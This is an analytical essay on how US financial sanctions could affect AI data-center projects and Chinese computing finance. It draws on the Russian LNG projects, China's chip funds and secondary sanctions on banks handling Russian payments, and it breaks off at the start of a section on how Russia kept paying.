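Suppose a Singaporean company called Merah Compute is building a $5 billion data center in Malaysia. Merah contributes $1 billion. American banks and funds have agreed to lend $3 billion, and Asian banks another $1 billion. Merah's money goes in first, so when the project has spent $2 billion, or 40% of its budget, the lenders have paid out $1 billion.

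By Epoch AI's figures, the building, cooling and electrical equipment would cost about $1.6 billion and the computing hardware $3.4 billion. If the building came first, it is now finished and contains $400 million of servers. The $3 billion that the lenders still hold would pay for the remaining servers.

On a Monday, OFAC places Merah under blocking sanctions. Merah owns all of the project company, so that company counts as blocked too.

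| Part of the project | What happens that week | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Loan payment of $200 million due on Thursday | American lenders must withhold their $150 million; Asian lenders may withhold their $50 million, and probably do | Merah and anyone waiting for that money |
| Dollar account in New York | The bank freezes it | Merah, and lenders who counted on the cash |
| Server orders | American suppliers stop deliveries | Merah, if it has paid deposits; the suppliers can probably resell the servers |
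| Local construction and maintenance | Can continue while money lasts in a Malaysian account, if the bank there is willing | Contractors with unpaid invoices |
| Installed servers | Keep running, but American companies stop repairs and software support | Tenants |
| Interest on the $1 billion | Keeps building up, but American lenders can't collect it without a license | Lenders |

The lenders have some protection, because the $1 billion of debt is secured on property that cost $2 billion. If a sale raised only 40% of that cost, or $800 million, they would lose $200 million, of which the American lenders would bear $150 million. Merah would lose its entire $1 billion. But the American lenders would need OFAC's permission to sell a blocked company's property. While they waited, the servers would lose about $80 million in value each year, assuming a five-year life.

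Merah would need $4 billion to replace the whole loan. Borrowing that amount at a rate two or three percentage points higher would cost an extra $80 million to $120 million a year. That is about 8% to 12% of the center's full annual cost, which is scaled down from Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt center.

Delay could cost Merah more than the higher interest rate. If its cost of capital is 8% a year, a one-year delay would cost $160 million on the $2 billion already spent. The servers' loss of value as they age would add $80 million, bringing the total to $240 million, at least twice the extra interest.

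New lenders wouldn't solve Merah's main problem, because no American company could sell it the other $3 billion of servers without a license. Blocking sanctions cut off loans and American equipment together, so we can't separate their effects in this example. The effects are easier to separate in two Russian gas projects.

### Yamal LNG

Yamal LNG is a $27 billion plant in the Russian Arctic that liquefies natural gas so ships can carry it. In 2014, while it was under construction, the United States barred Americans from making new long-term loans to its majority owner, the Russian company Novatek. The order did not freeze Novatek's assets or stop it from buying equipment and selling gas. Because Novatek owned 60% of Yamal at the time, the plant also lost access to long-term dollar loans. The loss of Western capital put the project's future in doubt, according to MarineLink's *Yamal LNG Project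 Received €780 Mln in Chinese Loans in July* (2016).

In April 2016, two Chinese state banks agreed to lend Yamal €9.3 billion and 9.8 billion yuan for 15 years, about $12.1 billion in total (Offshore Energy's *Yamal LNG secures $12 bln from Chinese banks*). Only about an eighth was in yuan. During construction, the interest rate was 3.3 percentage points above European and Chinese benchmarks. That is close to the 3.25 points proposed for CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan in 2026, although the benchmarks differ.

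Two Russian banks lent another €3.6 billion, according to The Barents Observer's *Chinese mega-deals in Yamal LNG*, and Russia's National Wealth Fund had already provided 150 billion rubles (Enerdata). China's Silk Road Fund bought 9.9% of the project for €1.1 billion. Japan's state development bank and the French and Italian export credit agencies also supported Yamal, according to The Asset. Export credit agencies normally help foreign customers buy equipment from the agency's home country, so Western governments were still helping a project that American lenders had to avoid.

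Yamal shipped its first gas in December 2017. It is not under blocking sanctions and still sells to Europe. EU countries imported a record 12.18 million tonnes of Russian Arctic LNG in the first nine months of 2026, for an estimated €7.88 billion (Humpert 2026, *EU Imports Record 12.18 Million Tonnes of Russian Arctic LNG*).

### Arctic LNG 2

Novatek planned for its next plant, Arctic LNG 2, to have three production lines and a total capacity of 19.8 million tonnes a year by 2026. On November 2, 2023, when the first line was almost ready to export, the United States placed the project itself under blocking sanctions.

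French, Chinese and Japanese partners owned 40% of Arctic LNG 2. By the end of 2023 they had suspended their participation, declaring that events outside their control prevented them from meeting their obligations. The two Chinese state companies among them asked Washington for exemptions. In August 2026, TotalEnergies completed the transfer of its 10% stake to a Novatek subsidiary (TotalEnergies, 2026). The project still owes TotalEnergies about $1.3 billion in shareholder loans, which it can repay only if sanctions allow. According to Euronext, TotalEnergies had already written off $4.1 billion on the project in 2022, before the blocking sanctions were imposed.

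Arctic LNG 2's most immediate problem was a lack of ships. It needs tankers that can break ice, and sanctions stopped a South Korean yard from delivering three it had finished. By April 2024, Novatek had suspended production. A Russian yard has since completed two such tankers, but the second is probably the last whose essential foreign parts arrived before the sanctions (Digges, 2026, *China keeps Arctic LNG 2 alive while Rosneft bets big*). Novatek and its partners have gradually assembled at least 18 tankers, including ordinary ones that carry gas onward from floating storage in less icy waters. The latest additions are about 20 years old (Staalesen, 2026, *Expanding Russian tanker fleet exports more Arctic LNG to China*).

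Arctic LNG 2's second production line has run at about half capacity because it has only two of its four power modules. A Chinese yard built all four, but the United States sanctioned the yard in January 2025, and the other two modules stayed there for more than a year. They left China in September 2026 on two ships that are also under US sanctions (Humpert (2026), *China Sends Key Arctic LNG 2 Modules to Russia*). Satellite images from July showed little work on the third line (Humpert (2026), *Arctic LNG 2 Train 3 Modules Offloaded at Novatek Yard*).

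Regular sales began in August 2025, about 21 months after the sanctions. China is the only customer, and Digges reports that it pays an estimated 30% to 40% less than the market price. It took 2.3 million tonnes between January and late August 2026. At that pace, annual sales would be about 3.5 million tonnes, less than a fifth of the planned capacity.

But sales are growing. Shipments along the eastern Arctic route rose to 1.54 million tonnes between June and November 2026, from 870,000 tonnes in the same months of 2025 (Kommersant's *По Севморпути в Азию за июнь—ноябрь отправили 4,45 млн тонн СПГ* (2026)). China has also been preparing a second terminal for the gas, according to Reuters' *China Lines Up Second LNG Terminal for Sanctioned Russian Cargoes, Sources Say* (2026).

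### Finance alone, or equipment and buyers too

Yamal lost one source of loans and replaced it within two years. Arctic LNG 2 had much more trouble because it also lacked equipment, customers and ships, including icebreaking tankers, and a friendly bank couldn't supply those.

Two projects are too few to settle the question, especially because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought many other restrictions in the time between them. Chinese companies also held back in 2023 but were buying the gas by 2025. Digges cites the environmental group Bellona, which thinks Beijing now expects "no secondary sanctions". So the pressure on equipment and buyers weakens if foreign companies stop believing the threat of secondary sanctions.

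Like Arctic LNG 2, a data center under blocking sanctions would need specialized equipment from a few suppliers. Its product would be easier to deliver, however, because a tenant in Shanghai can use a Malaysian data center over an ordinary internet connection, while gas needs a tanker and a terminal. Once the chips are running, sanctions would create no obstacle equivalent to Arctic LNG 2's lack of ships.

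Chips also lose value much faster than gas plants. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan from August 2026 runs for about five years, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Yamal's Chinese loans run for 15. A 21-month delay would take 35% of the CoreWeave loan's term but only 12% of Yamal's. Novatek can sell the same gas later, but Merah's installed servers would be far behind the newest ones.

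Merah hasn't bought its servers yet, so it has none that would become outdated during the delay. If it found a supplier two years later, it could spend the $3 billion on better chips. The delay would hurt a developer trying to keep up with the leading AI companies more than one that just wanted a working data center eventually.

### Losses to American lenders and savers

Sanctions on a borrower can also hurt its lenders. Blackstone Credit & Insurance was the main investor in an $8.5 billion CoreWeave loan in March 2026, the first loan backed by GPUs to get an investment-grade rating (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Insurers and pension funds hold much of their money in investment-grade debt, so such ratings make it easier for them to lend. According to CoreWeave, a later $3.1 billion loan was the first of its kind sold to a wider group of investors. Spreading a loan across more investors reduces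 each one's loss, but gives more of them a reason to oppose sanctions on the borrower.

The American lenders' $150 million loss on Merah would be tiny compared with the more than $680 billion of AI-related debt that the Federal Reserve has counted. Sanctions on several large borrowers at once would be more serious, because lenders might then charge more to any foreign project that could be sanctioned next. The government can put the most financial pressure on projects with a lot of American money in them, but Americans would also lose the most on those projects. Sanctions on a center built with Chinese loans would cost American savers almost nothing, but cutting off American credit wouldn't hurt the center either.

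Concern about higher prices at home can weaken sanctions before they start. In September 2026, President Trump signed a law requiring sanctions on Yamal's majority owner unless the president waived them. The Senate had passed it 86 to 11 (Humpert (2026), in *US sanctions could shake Europe’s Russian LNG plans*). In October, Trump waived key sanctions and tariffs under the law days before they were due to take effect. Analysts had said the measures could raise oil prices shortly before the midterm elections (Singh and Ward (2026), in *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*).

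### Wind-down licenses

OFAC can reduce the losses with a wind-down license, which gives people a limited time to end their dealings with a blocked company. One such license for blocked banks let customers withdraw funds and securities, cancel letters of credit, and amend or cancel performance guarantees, according to *OFAC Russia FAQ 973*.

A 60-day license could let American lenders accept repayment from Merah or sell their loans to foreign banks. It would need to exclude server deliveries and further loan payouts to Merah. Otherwise, if the remaining $3 billion of servers were due at a steady rate over a year, Merah would receive nearly $500 million worth in those 60 days.

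OFAC sometimes extends its licenses repeatedly. In October 2026, about a year after it blocked the Russian oil company Lukoil, it authorized certain dealings with Lukoil's Bulgarian businesses until April 24, 2027 (Euronews, *US extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil*, 2026). Such extensions can protect fuel supplies and jobs, but they let part of a sanctioned company's business continue.

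OFAC could instead license the sale of Merah's whole project to an acceptable buyer, with Merah's share of the price going into a frozen account. The lenders could recover their money, and the new owner could finish the center. OFAC would have to make sure the buyer wasn't acting for Merah and that Merah couldn't keep using the servers as a tenant.

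## Can China pay for its computing without dollars?

Chinese state banks replaced the Western loans that Yamal LNG lost. Computing inside China depends on foreign lenders much less than Yamal did, because the government, the banks, the builders and a growing share of the chip suppliers are Chinese and pay one another in yuan. China needs foreign currency mainly to buy the tools and memory for its chips. Its large internet companies also raise some of their money abroad.

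### The national chip fund

The best-known source of state money is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024).

The third phase has 19 state shareholders. The finance ministry has the largest stake, having committed 60 billion yuan, or about 17% of the total. The six largest state-owned banks together committed 114 billion yuan, about a third, and told their shareholders in 2024 that they would pay it over ten years. If all 19 pay at that pace, the third phase will receive about $4.8 billion a year. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, alone spent $7.3 billion on plants and equipment in 2024, so the fund supplements the industry's other money.

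Phase three also put 60 billion yuan into a 60.06 billion yuan national AI fund set up in January 2025, according to *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The AI fund has 13 years to invest in young companies that work on computing power, algorithms, data and applications.

Suppose a chipmaker is to receive 1 billion yuan from phase three. The money moves roughly like this:

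1. The finance ministry and the state banks pay part of their promised capital into phase three's account at a Chinese bank.
2. Phase three passes the money to a smaller fund, whose managers choose the investments.
3. The smaller fund buys new shares in the chipmaker, which receives the 1 billion yuan in its own Chinese account.
4. The chipmaker pays builders, staff and Chinese suppliers in yuan.
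5. If it needs a foreign machine, its bank exchanges yuan for dollars, euros or yen and sends the payment abroad.

Through the fourth step, the banks settle using accounts at China's central bank, much as JPMorgan and Citibank settle through the Federal Reserve. No American bank holds the money at any point, so US officials cannot interrupt the funding. They can still learn a lot about it, because the fund's size and shareholders are public.

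State data centers are funded more directly. The finance ministry sells long-term bonds, mostly to Chinese banks and insurers, and the government allots the proceeds to projects. Policy banks, which lend for government purposes, can add more. In 2026, they placed 800 billion yuan ($120 billion) through a new financing program (Fan, 2026, *China's Policy Banks Complete 800 Billion Yuan Financing Push*). Much of the money went to emerging industries, though the program also covers ordinary infrastructure. Commercial banks can lend the rest, and an operator such as China Mobile then pays its builders and Huawei in yuan.

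OFAC could put phase three under blocking sanctions. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, the AI fund would then probably count as blocked too, because phase three supplied 99.9% of its capital. The rule would rarely block the companies the funds invest in, since funds like these usually buy minority stakes. A blocked fund could still pay Chinese companies in yuan.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a network of computing hubs. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, was helping to draft it. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the hubs. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips.

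The money would come mainly from government bonds, some with terms of more than ten years, and from state funds for strategic industries, with bank loans and private capital adding to it. The government can raise all of this in yuan. At 400 billion yuan a year, the plan would cost little more than 1% of what Chinese governments spend from their general budgets.

The plan was still in early discussions in June, and no final version seems to be public. In late August, the NDRC was still working out how to finance the six infrastructure networks, which include computing, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026).

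In July, an NDRC spokesperson gave a larger figure, saying that computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies (Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026)). The earlier figure left out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, which may explain much of the difference.

Neither sum is large by American standards. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials had already given the 2 trillion yuan projection in January 2025. It calls the number "peanuts" compared with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were due to invest in 2026.

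State companies have started building before the plan is final. China Mobile began work on three gigawatt-scale sites in 2026 and will add two in 2027, bringing its total to seven, according to Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026). The company expects to spend 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, on computing in 2027. At Epoch AI's American prices, that would pay for the building, cooling and electrical equipment for one gigawatt of capacity, with almost nothing left for servers. Construction costs less in China, and some tenants may bring their own servers, but China Mobile will probably finish its buildings well before it can fill them with chips.

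### Local governments, stock markets and DeepSeek

Local governments run their own investment funds. Beijing announced one of 100 billion yuan for AI and robotics in February 2025, and Shenzhen announced one of 10 billion. Government investment funds of all kinds had 7.7 trillion yuan in commitments nationwide by the end of 2024, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Commitments can exceed the cash available because investors may not have paid in the full amount yet.

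These funds waste a lot of money. Local officials change posts every three to five years, so they favor projects that show results quickly, and they often require a company to invest locally in return. Many data centers have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity since the 2023 boom, and local authorities and companies have scrapped more than 100 projects. Private funds also put pressure on companies, since more than 80% of Chinese venture deals let the investor demand the money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a deadline for listing its shares.

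Stock markets are another source of yuan. Moore Threads, a GPU designer, raised 8 billion yuan in Shanghai in December 2025. Others have listed in Hong Kong, including the chip designer Biren and the model developers MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai). Hong Kong shares trade in Hong Kong dollars, which banks settle locally, so a listing there doesn't need a US bank either. However, foreigners can buy the shares, and the Hong Kong dollar's peg to the US dollar means the city's banks still need some US dollars.

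DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer, held its first funding round in 2026 and raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to The Information. The round valued the company at more than $50 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, planned to be the largest investor, and the battery maker CATL also planned to take part. The proceeds would pay for about 260 training runs like the $28.2 million one priced earlier, if DeepSeek could get the chips.

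Private money of this kind is now much larger than the national AI fund. AI companies in Beijing raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That implies around 300 billion yuan across China in six months, five times what the national AI fund will invest in 13 years. Some of this money may have come from other state funds or from abroad.

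Chinese model developers also borrow less than American ones. *China's central bank to strengthen financing support for AI companies* (2026) reports that Pan Gongsheng, the bank's governor, said on December 3, 2026 that the major developers rely more on selling shares and make little use of complex debt. Pan is promoting the industry, so he has reason to describe it favorably. If he is right, few of these companies have foreign lenders who could stop paying out a loan, as Merah's lenders would.

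### What still needs foreign currency

The last column below is a judgment about how easily Chinese buyers could manage without each item.

| Item | Usual currency | Could the US stop the payment? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip-making tools | Dollars | Yes | Dutch, Japanese or Chinese tools for some steps |
| Dutch and Japanese tools | Mostly euros and yen | Only with help from those countries, or by threatening banks | Poor for the most advanced printing machines |
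| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly dollars | Yes, if it could identify the buyer | Stockpiles and a small Chinese supply |
| Nvidia chips | Dollars | Yes, if it could identify the buyer | Huawei and other Chinese chips |
| Bonds sold abroad | Dollars or yuan | Dollar bonds only | Yuan bonds, company cash, state banks |
| Shares sold abroad | US and Hong Kong dollars | American buyers only | Shanghai listings, state funds |

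China bought about $50 billion of Chinese and foreign chip-making equipment in 2024. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits, invoices mostly in euros, so a payment from Shanghai can clear entirely in Europe. But if ASML lacks a required export license, it can't make the sale in any currency.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024, so there should be few legal payments left to block. A smuggler's payments would look like those in the GPU cases.

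The US government has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, but shipments hadn't begun by June 2026, according to Bloomberg. Payments for those chips would be in dollars, so an American bank could easily stop them, but the government wouldn't need a bank's help to cancel sales it had approved.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have used foreign investors' money for years, but they also have other sources of funding. Alibaba sold $3.2 billion of convertible bonds in September 2025, mostly to pay for data centers. The sale equaled about 6% of the 380 billion yuan it had said it would invest in cloud computing and AI over three years. In the same month, Tencent sold 9 billion yuan of bonds outside mainland China and Baidu sold 4.4 billion. Both sales were in yuan, so companies can raise money from foreign investors without using dollars.

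The companies' existing shares matter even less for construction. Alibaba and Baidu trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, while Tencent's main listing is in Hong Kong. When an American fund buys Alibaba shares in New York, the money goes to the seller, not to Alibaba. Ending that trade would hurt shareholders and make it harder for Alibaba to sell new shares later, but it wouldn't take money out of a data center already under construction.

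### Keeping American investors out

The securities-only sanctions bar Americans from buying certain Chinese companies' shares and bonds. President Trump introduced them by order in November 2020, and President Biden revised the order in June 2021. The targets include SMIC and the two phone companies that would run most of the new computing hubs, China Mobile and China Telecom. The New York Stock Exchange removed both phone companies in 2021. They then listed in Shanghai, where each raised roughly 50 billion yuan.

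The US Treasury put SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, on the list in December 2021, while the company was selling shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American buyers and began trading about two weeks late. It still raised the roughly $740 million it had planned, with Chinese state-backed investors among the main buyers.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu don't seem to be on that list. US officials considered adding them in January 2021 and decided against it. The Pentagon put Tencent on a separate list of military companies in 2025, which restricts defense contracts but doesn't stop investors from buying the shares.

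Separate outbound investment rules cover private investments, such as buying a stake in a startup. They grew out of an order by Biden in August 2023 and took effect on January 2, 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The rules prohibit Americans from making some investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies, and require them to notify the Treasury of others. For most AI models, the ban applies when the training run exceeds 10^25 calculations, and the duty to notify starts at 10^23. The $28.2 million run is right at the 10^25 limit.

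Congress put the program into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to write new regulations. The Treasury's proposal of October 22, 2026 would go much further than the current rules by barring investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes the prohibitions as unusually broad for this administration. The public can comment until December 7.

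According to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), the proposed rule applies only to investments above $50,000 and excludes many financial ones, including stock purchases. Under it, an American fund couldn't put money into DeepSeek but could probably still buy MiniMax shares on the Hong Kong exchange.

American money has left Chinese venture capital. Dollar funds' share of fundraising there fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025, according to Wang. Many international firms split off their Chinese businesses or withdrew before the rules took effect. But foreign investors' share of venture deals by value had already fallen from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Beijing's crackdown on its internet companies in 2021 and a dispute over auditing Chinese companies listed in New York also drove investors away, so it is hard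 to say how much of the fall the rules caused.

Losing American investors hurt at first. In 2024, Chinese venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade, and state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money. But two years later, DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion. American investors may also have supplied contacts and experience that a state fund can't, though the effect of losing these is hard to measure.

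### Sanctioning the large state banks

People disagree about whether financial sanctions can reach domestic Chinese computing. Those who think they can point to the banks that fund it, which they consider exposed even if the payments aren't. The six banks in the chip fund do a lot of business in dollars. They finance China's trade, lend to companies abroad and hold accounts with American banks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, lists five of them among the banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system.

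The United States could tell these banks to choose between supporting Chinese AI and keeping their dollar accounts, though the president would probably have to issue a new order first. Similar threats made smaller Chinese banks more cautious about Russian trade.

A large bank might well give in to sanctions pressure, but that would do little harm to China's chipmakers. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) promised 21.5 billion yuan to phase three of the national chip fund, less than 0.05% of its assets, so it could easily give up the stake. The finance ministry could take over all six banks' commitments, which total 114 billion yuan, or about 9% of the special long-term bonds it planned to sell in 2025.

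Beijing could also move the business to a bank that has no dollar accounts to lose. The United States cut the small Bank of Kunlun off from its financial system in 2012 over its dealings with Iran, and Kunlun later became China's main channel for Iranian payments. A bank like that could lend yuan to Huawei without fear of OFAC sanctions. It would need much more capital to finance the whole industry, but the government could provide that.

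If Beijing refused to back down, Washington would have to carry out the threat or drop it. Cutting off ICBC would force Chinese importers and exporters to find another way to make and receive dollar payments, and some would not find one in time. The two countries traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024, and US companies would also struggle to pay suppliers or collect what Chinese customers owed them. China could retaliate by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals, which American manufacturers need.

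A 2023 cyberattack on ICBC's New York brokerage, which settles trades in US government bonds, showed the financial risk on a small scale. The attack disabled systems at the brokerage, which temporarily owed BNY Mellon, an American bank, $9 billion and needed more capital from ICBC. If ICBC lost all its dollar business at once, the shock would be far larger.

The United States doesn't seem to have blocked any of the six banks. A threat this costly to carry out would be believable in a war or a similar emergency, but probably not in response to another data center in Inner Mongolia.

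### Is money or chip output the tighter limit?

For computing inside China, chip output is very probably the tighter limit. Spent evenly, the 2 trillion yuan plan would come to about $59 billion a year. If chips and servers took about 55% of that, as in Epoch AI's American data center, and Chinese suppliers provided 80% of them, the plan would need roughly $26 billion of Chinese hardware a year. Huawei projects about $12 billion of revenue from processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Other server parts account for some of the gap, and Huawei's Chinese competitors could fill some of it, but Alibaba and other private companies want the same chips.

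The government's target for computing capacity leads to a similar answer. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2026 (one EFLOPS is 10^18 calculations per second) and aims for 9,800 by 2030, according to eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). If the figures count 16-bit calculations, China would have to add the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s a year to meet the target. Huawei shipped around 812,000 chips in 2025, and most were slower than an H100.

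More money wouldn't quickly raise that output. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced stable process was already running at over 93% of capacity, and that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many processors Huawei can assemble. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls advanced chipmaking an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up.

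Some Chinese chip investments have also been expensive failures. A chipmaker backed by the city of Wuhan closed in 2021, after three years of investment, without selling a chip. In 2022, the authorities opened corruption investigations into the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that managed it.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that output is growing. China's first cluster of 100,000 AI chips made entirely at home was running by July 2026, according to Yuyuan Tiantian's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences*. The cluster has about an eighth as many chips as Huawei shipped in 2025. State money helped build the factories that make such chips, so over ten years funding and output aren't really separate limits. If China solved its problems with tools and memory, $59 billion a year might be too little to keep up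 with American companies. But that shortage would be in yuan, and US sanctions could do little to make it worse.

Foreign chips are a partial exception. According to an estimate cited by Tom's Hardware, China's AI chip market may reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese suppliers meeting only about 76% of demand. That would leave private Chinese companies looking for about $16 billion of foreign chips that year. State-funded data centers are no longer allowed to use foreign AI chips, so the buyers would mostly be companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek, and many of them would have to pay in dollars.

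## Did pressure on foreign banks reduce Russia's chip imports?

The United States has already tried to cut Russia off from chips by threatening the foreign banks that handled its payments, most of them in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Many of these banks refused Russian business, and Russia's total imports fell by about a tenth for half a year before its companies found other ways to pay. The effect on chips is harder to measure because Western export controls had been restricting chip sales to Russia since 2022.

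### Executive Order 14114

President Biden signed the order on December 22, 2023. It exposes a foreign bank to secondary sanctions if the bank handles a significant transaction, or provides any service, involving Russia's military industry. According to the text published by OFAC, this includes helping to supply Russia, even indirectly, with goods that the Treasury specifies. The Treasury can freeze such a bank's property, or make US banks close or restrict its correspondent accounts.

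At first, the order covered dealings with about 1,200 Russian people and companies, according to the financial blogger Koning (2024). Foreign banks could still serve other Russians, even those under ordinary US sanctions. In June 2024, OFAC widened the definition of Russia's military industry to include everyone it had blocked under its main Russia order (Fernandez and Caballero, *OFAC Expands Secondary Sanctions Targeting FFIs Transacting with Sanctioned Russian Persons*, 2024). That added Russia's two largest banks, Sberbank and VTB, so a Chinese bank now risked penalties by accepting a payment for shoes from a Sberbank account. Merely keeping an account for a blocked person could bring penalties, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Payments that OFAC had authorized, such as those for food and medicine, remained safe.

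### Why banks refused lawful payments

A bank can face these penalties even if it didn't know what a payment was for, according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). It also risks losing far more than it earns from Russia. Suppose a Turkish bank earns $2 million a year from Russian payments and $200 million from business that requires dollars. If handling Russian payments raises the chance of losing its dollar accounts above 1% a year, the bank is better off refusing them.

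Banks rarely earned enough from a payment to justify checking it. Russia's $12.5 billion of sensitive imports in 2023 came in more than a million transactions, according to the journalist Aris, which makes the average at most $12,500. A bank that charged 0.5% would earn about $60 on a payment of that size, less than an hour of a sanctions lawyer's time would cost.

In 2024, banks in China, Turkey, Armenia and Kazakhstan increasingly rejected Russian payments, including many for goods that no sanctions covered. OSW's *Russia's weak spot* (2024), a commentary from a Warsaw research center, reports that importers of cars, electronics, clothing and Indian steel had the worst problems. Banks took longer to check payments and returned most of those they refused. In late August, Emirati banks also rejected payments for Chinese electronics when the final customer was Russian. Many Chinese institutions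 treated all yuan from Russia's financial system as "tainted".

Wally Adeyemo, then US deputy Treasury secretary, said in early 2024 that banks were being more careful about doing any business with Russia, "which is exactly what we wanted", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

Russia and China reportedly settle more than 90% of their trade in yuan or rubles (Ribakova, *Export Controls and Technology Transfer*, 2025), so American banks could neither see nor stop most of these payments. The threat of sanctions still worked because the large Chinese banks cared much more about their dollar business than about trade with Russia, which accounts for only about 4% of China's foreign trade. A source close to the Russian government complained that China "sometimes" let Russia down and "stops payments" (The Moscow Times, 2025).

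### What happened to Russia's imports

The best figures cover the common high-priority list, 50 types of goods that the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan consider critical to Russian weapons. Chips make up only the first of the list's six tiers. The others include radio equipment, navigation devices, bearings and machine tools, so total imports can fall without chip imports falling. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, and researchers now rely mainly on its trading partners' data.

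China's monthly sales of these goods to Russia peaked at over $600 million in December 2023, the month of the order. By the following spring they were just over $300 million, according to *Behind the Scenes* (Sher 2024). Comparing against a record month exaggerates the fall, but sales didn't return to the peak. OSW puts them at $1.9 billion for the first half of 2025, or about $317 million a month, some 7% less than a year earlier.

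Trade in several types of goods fell at the start of 2024 but recovered during the year, according to the Atlantic Council. China's direct shipments of chips declined somewhat in the later months, but Hong Kong is a bigger supplier. Before the invasion, Russia bought about $20 million worth of chips a month from the Netherlands alone, and Hong Kong's shipments have barely replaced that amount, according to the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). Some of Hong Kong's shipments are probably Western chips that traders resell at a markup.

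The same researchers describe a much sharper change in India. In 2023, Russia typically bought $1 million to $10 million a month of Indian goods in the tier that covers basic electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Those purchases reached $69 million in June 2024. In July, Adeyemo reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association, warning banks about payments for sensitive goods going to Russia. Purchases still rose to $137 million in August, possibly because buyers had already paid for some orders, then fell 95% to $7 million in September. The letter seems to have had this effect without the United States cutting off any Indian banks, although Risinger and colleagues think that efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade may also have played a small part.

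Russia's imports of all goods were about 9% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, and its electronics imports were 18% lower, according to the analysis site Re: Russia (2024). Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about 20% in the first seven months of the year, according to OSW. China's exports to Russia fell by more than 10% in March and April, but by August they were 10% higher than a year before.

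### The price Russia paid

Russia pays more than other buyers for many of these goods. In a later edition of the KSE tracker, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, measured the difference for each type of good and each month:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price others pay) − 1

Russia's premium on Chinese high-priority goods reached about 300% in 2025, meaning that it paid four times as much as China's other customers. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. These figures are averages that cap extreme prices and give more weight to goods sold in larger numbers. Russia may be buying better versions of some goods, which would make its premium look larger than it is.

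*From Sanctions to Price Surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a study from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), compares the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion. According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Chinese export prices to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reports that China's exports of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76% in value while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.0). The dollar value of exports can therefore rise even when Russia receives fewer goods.

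The bank order probably didn't cause most of these increases. The premium on Chinese goods doubled in 2023, before Biden signed the order, and didn't rise immediately afterwards. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) found that Turkish exporters had also raised their prices after the invasion and increasingly asked for cash in advance. But a seller who isn't sure of getting paid has good reason to charge more, so payment problems may have helped keep prices high.

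### How Russia kept paying

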